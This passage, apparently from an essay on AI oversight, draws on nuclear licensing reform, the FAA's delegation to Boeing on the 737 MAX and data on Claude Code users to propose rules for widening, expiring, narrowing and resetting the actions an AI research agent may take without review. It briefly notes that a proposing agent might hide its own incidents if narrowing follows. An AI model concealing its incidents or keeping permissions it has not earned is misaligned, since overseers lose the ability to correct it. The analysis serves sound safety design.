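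No operating record could confirm such small risks directly. The NRC's existing guidance treats an increase of less than one in a million per year in the chance of core damage as very small. Showing a rate that low only from a record with no core damage would take three million reactor-years, or more than 30,000 years for the whole US fleet. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, which fail often enough for those rates to be measured. An AI laboratory has no comparable data on the parts of a model.

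The other change would relax criterion (viii), the control on methods of evaluation. Part 53, the NRC's licensing framework for commercial reactors finalized in March 2026, has a similar control but also allows methods covered by an NRC-approved industry standard. Under the July proposal, if the NRC had approved a company's process for checking the accuracy of a type of calculation, the company could adopt a new method for that type without asking. The agency would review the checking process instead of each new method, and it would approve a separate process for each method of evaluation because it thinks no single process would suit them all.

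The case for this is reasonable. Modern simulations can be more accurate than the methods in many plants' original safety reports, and companies may keep using inferior tools to avoid an amendment. But the decades of safe operation that the NRC cites came with the control on methods in place, so that record is not evidence of what would happen without it. The NRC also expects the change to be especially useful for advanced reactors, but these often have little operating data when they are licensed, so this part of the case does not rest on a long safe record.

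The proposal is not yet final. ANS gives August 31 as the deadline for comments, and POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the chairman aims to bring a final version to the commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In US aviation, delegation has grown over many years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf. It used to appoint the individual engineers at Boeing who did this work. Under a system it created in 2005, it authorized the company itself, and Boeing chose and managed the engineers.

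The class also grew during a single project. The Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in 2020 that the FAA at first delegated to Boeing 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 plans.

The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing first designed it to move the horizontal part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA engineers responsible for the aircraft did not know the final figure. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS. The crashes killed 346 people.

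Delegation may not have caused the crashes, because FAA staff working from the same incomplete information might also have missed the flaw. But the 737's long record gave little protection because it came mostly from aircraft without this software. Giving Boeing a larger role also made it less likely that someone outside the company would ask about the difference.

The FAA was also slow to act after the first crash. It warned pilots how to respond to the fault but let the aircraft keep flying. That December, it estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it grounded the 737 MAX only after the second crash.

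In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it inside large manufacturers. It also barred the agency from delegating decisions on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA had already taken back responsibility for issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025, it began to return some of that work, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the agency compare Boeing's decisions with its own before it delegates more.

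### Users who stop approving each action

People who use coding agents informally widen the range of actions they allow without approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, found that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

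The rise in interruptions may mean that people move from approving actions beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more cautious and treats the rise as small. People also have more to interrupt when an agent runs without approvals, so the higher rate may not mean they supervise it better.

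The study doesn't show that this extra trust is justified. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the increase may come from users setting it up the way they always wanted it. People who had a bad experience may also have stopped before their 750th session, leaving a group for whom the agent happened to work well. The study also doesn't measure how much harm users failed to notice.

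The limits also widened quickly, with the longest uninterrupted runs growing from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic infers that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. The smooth increase also means that users did not become noticeably more careful when a new model arrived, even though their experience was with the old one.

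### Rules for widening and narrowing

A laboratory can still learn from a good record if it decides in advance how the record will change the class.

Widening one dimension at a time makes new evidence easier to interpret. The laboratory could raise the limit on dialogues from 35% to 40% and leave the permitted learning rates alone. People would examine every change in the new range at first. If the first 59 are all clean, the laboratory can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are harmful, and 299 clean changes would reduce that to 1%. At ten such changes a week, it would take about six weeks to reach 59 and seven months to reach 299. The laboratory would also have to exclude from the class any change that combines a high learning rate with 40% dialogues until it had tested the two together.

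Under **expiry by default**, a permission ends unless someone renews it, as with the Army Corps of Engineers' general permits. The NRC has proposed the opposite for some approvals. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that a September proposal would remove the expiry date from standard design approvals. The July proposal would do the same for early site permits, but companies could rely on time-sensitive information for only 20 years without updating it. A laboratory could likewise set no expiry date for an approved class but require its supporting evidence to be updated after a fixed period. Twenty years may suit reactor site data, but test results for an AI model can be out of date within months.

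**Automatic narrowing** returns the class to an earlier, smaller version after an incident, before anyone has established the cause. Under such a rule, the FAA would have had to justify keeping the 737 MAX in the air after the first crash, rather than justify grounding it. The trigger must be chosen carefully, because even a class with an acceptable harm rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of at least one harmful change in 1,000. The laboratory could narrow the class after a single serious harm but only investigate a minor one. Like a suspension, narrowing can discourage the proposer from reporting its own incidents, so it works best when someone else looks for them.

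A **reset when the proposing model changes** stops a new model from receiving permissions granted on a weaker model's record. It is the most burdensome of these rules. If the laboratory replaces its research agent three times a year, each agent's record covers only four months, and from a clean record of that length the laboratory can conclude only that there would be fewer than about nine harmful changes a year. A higher volume of changes would not lower that limit, for the reason given earlier.

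Expecting a new model to be safer doesn't justify simply applying the old model's record to it. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn that an assessor who starts from what the record showed about the old software can reach conclusions that are too optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new software is more reliable. A more capable AI model may also not be safer than the one it replaces.

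After a reset, the laboratory could individually review the new agent's first 299 changes within the envelope, which would take about 180 hours, or a week and a half for its three reviewers. It could then restore pre-authorization for the part of the class where mistakes are mild and easy to find, and keep reviewing the rest case by case until it had better evidence.

Of the four rules, the reset most directly addresses METR's finding that risk was low mainly because capabilities were limited. Expiry and one-dimensional widening would let a stronger model use its predecessor's permissions for a while, and automatic narrowing happens only after harm. But the laboratory must decide what counts as a new model. If every small update triggered a reset, the approved class would hardly ever be open. If only major releases did, a series of small updates could produce a very different model that kept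 the original permissions. The laboratory can avoid the second problem by keeping a frozen copy of the model that earned the record and comparing updated models with it.
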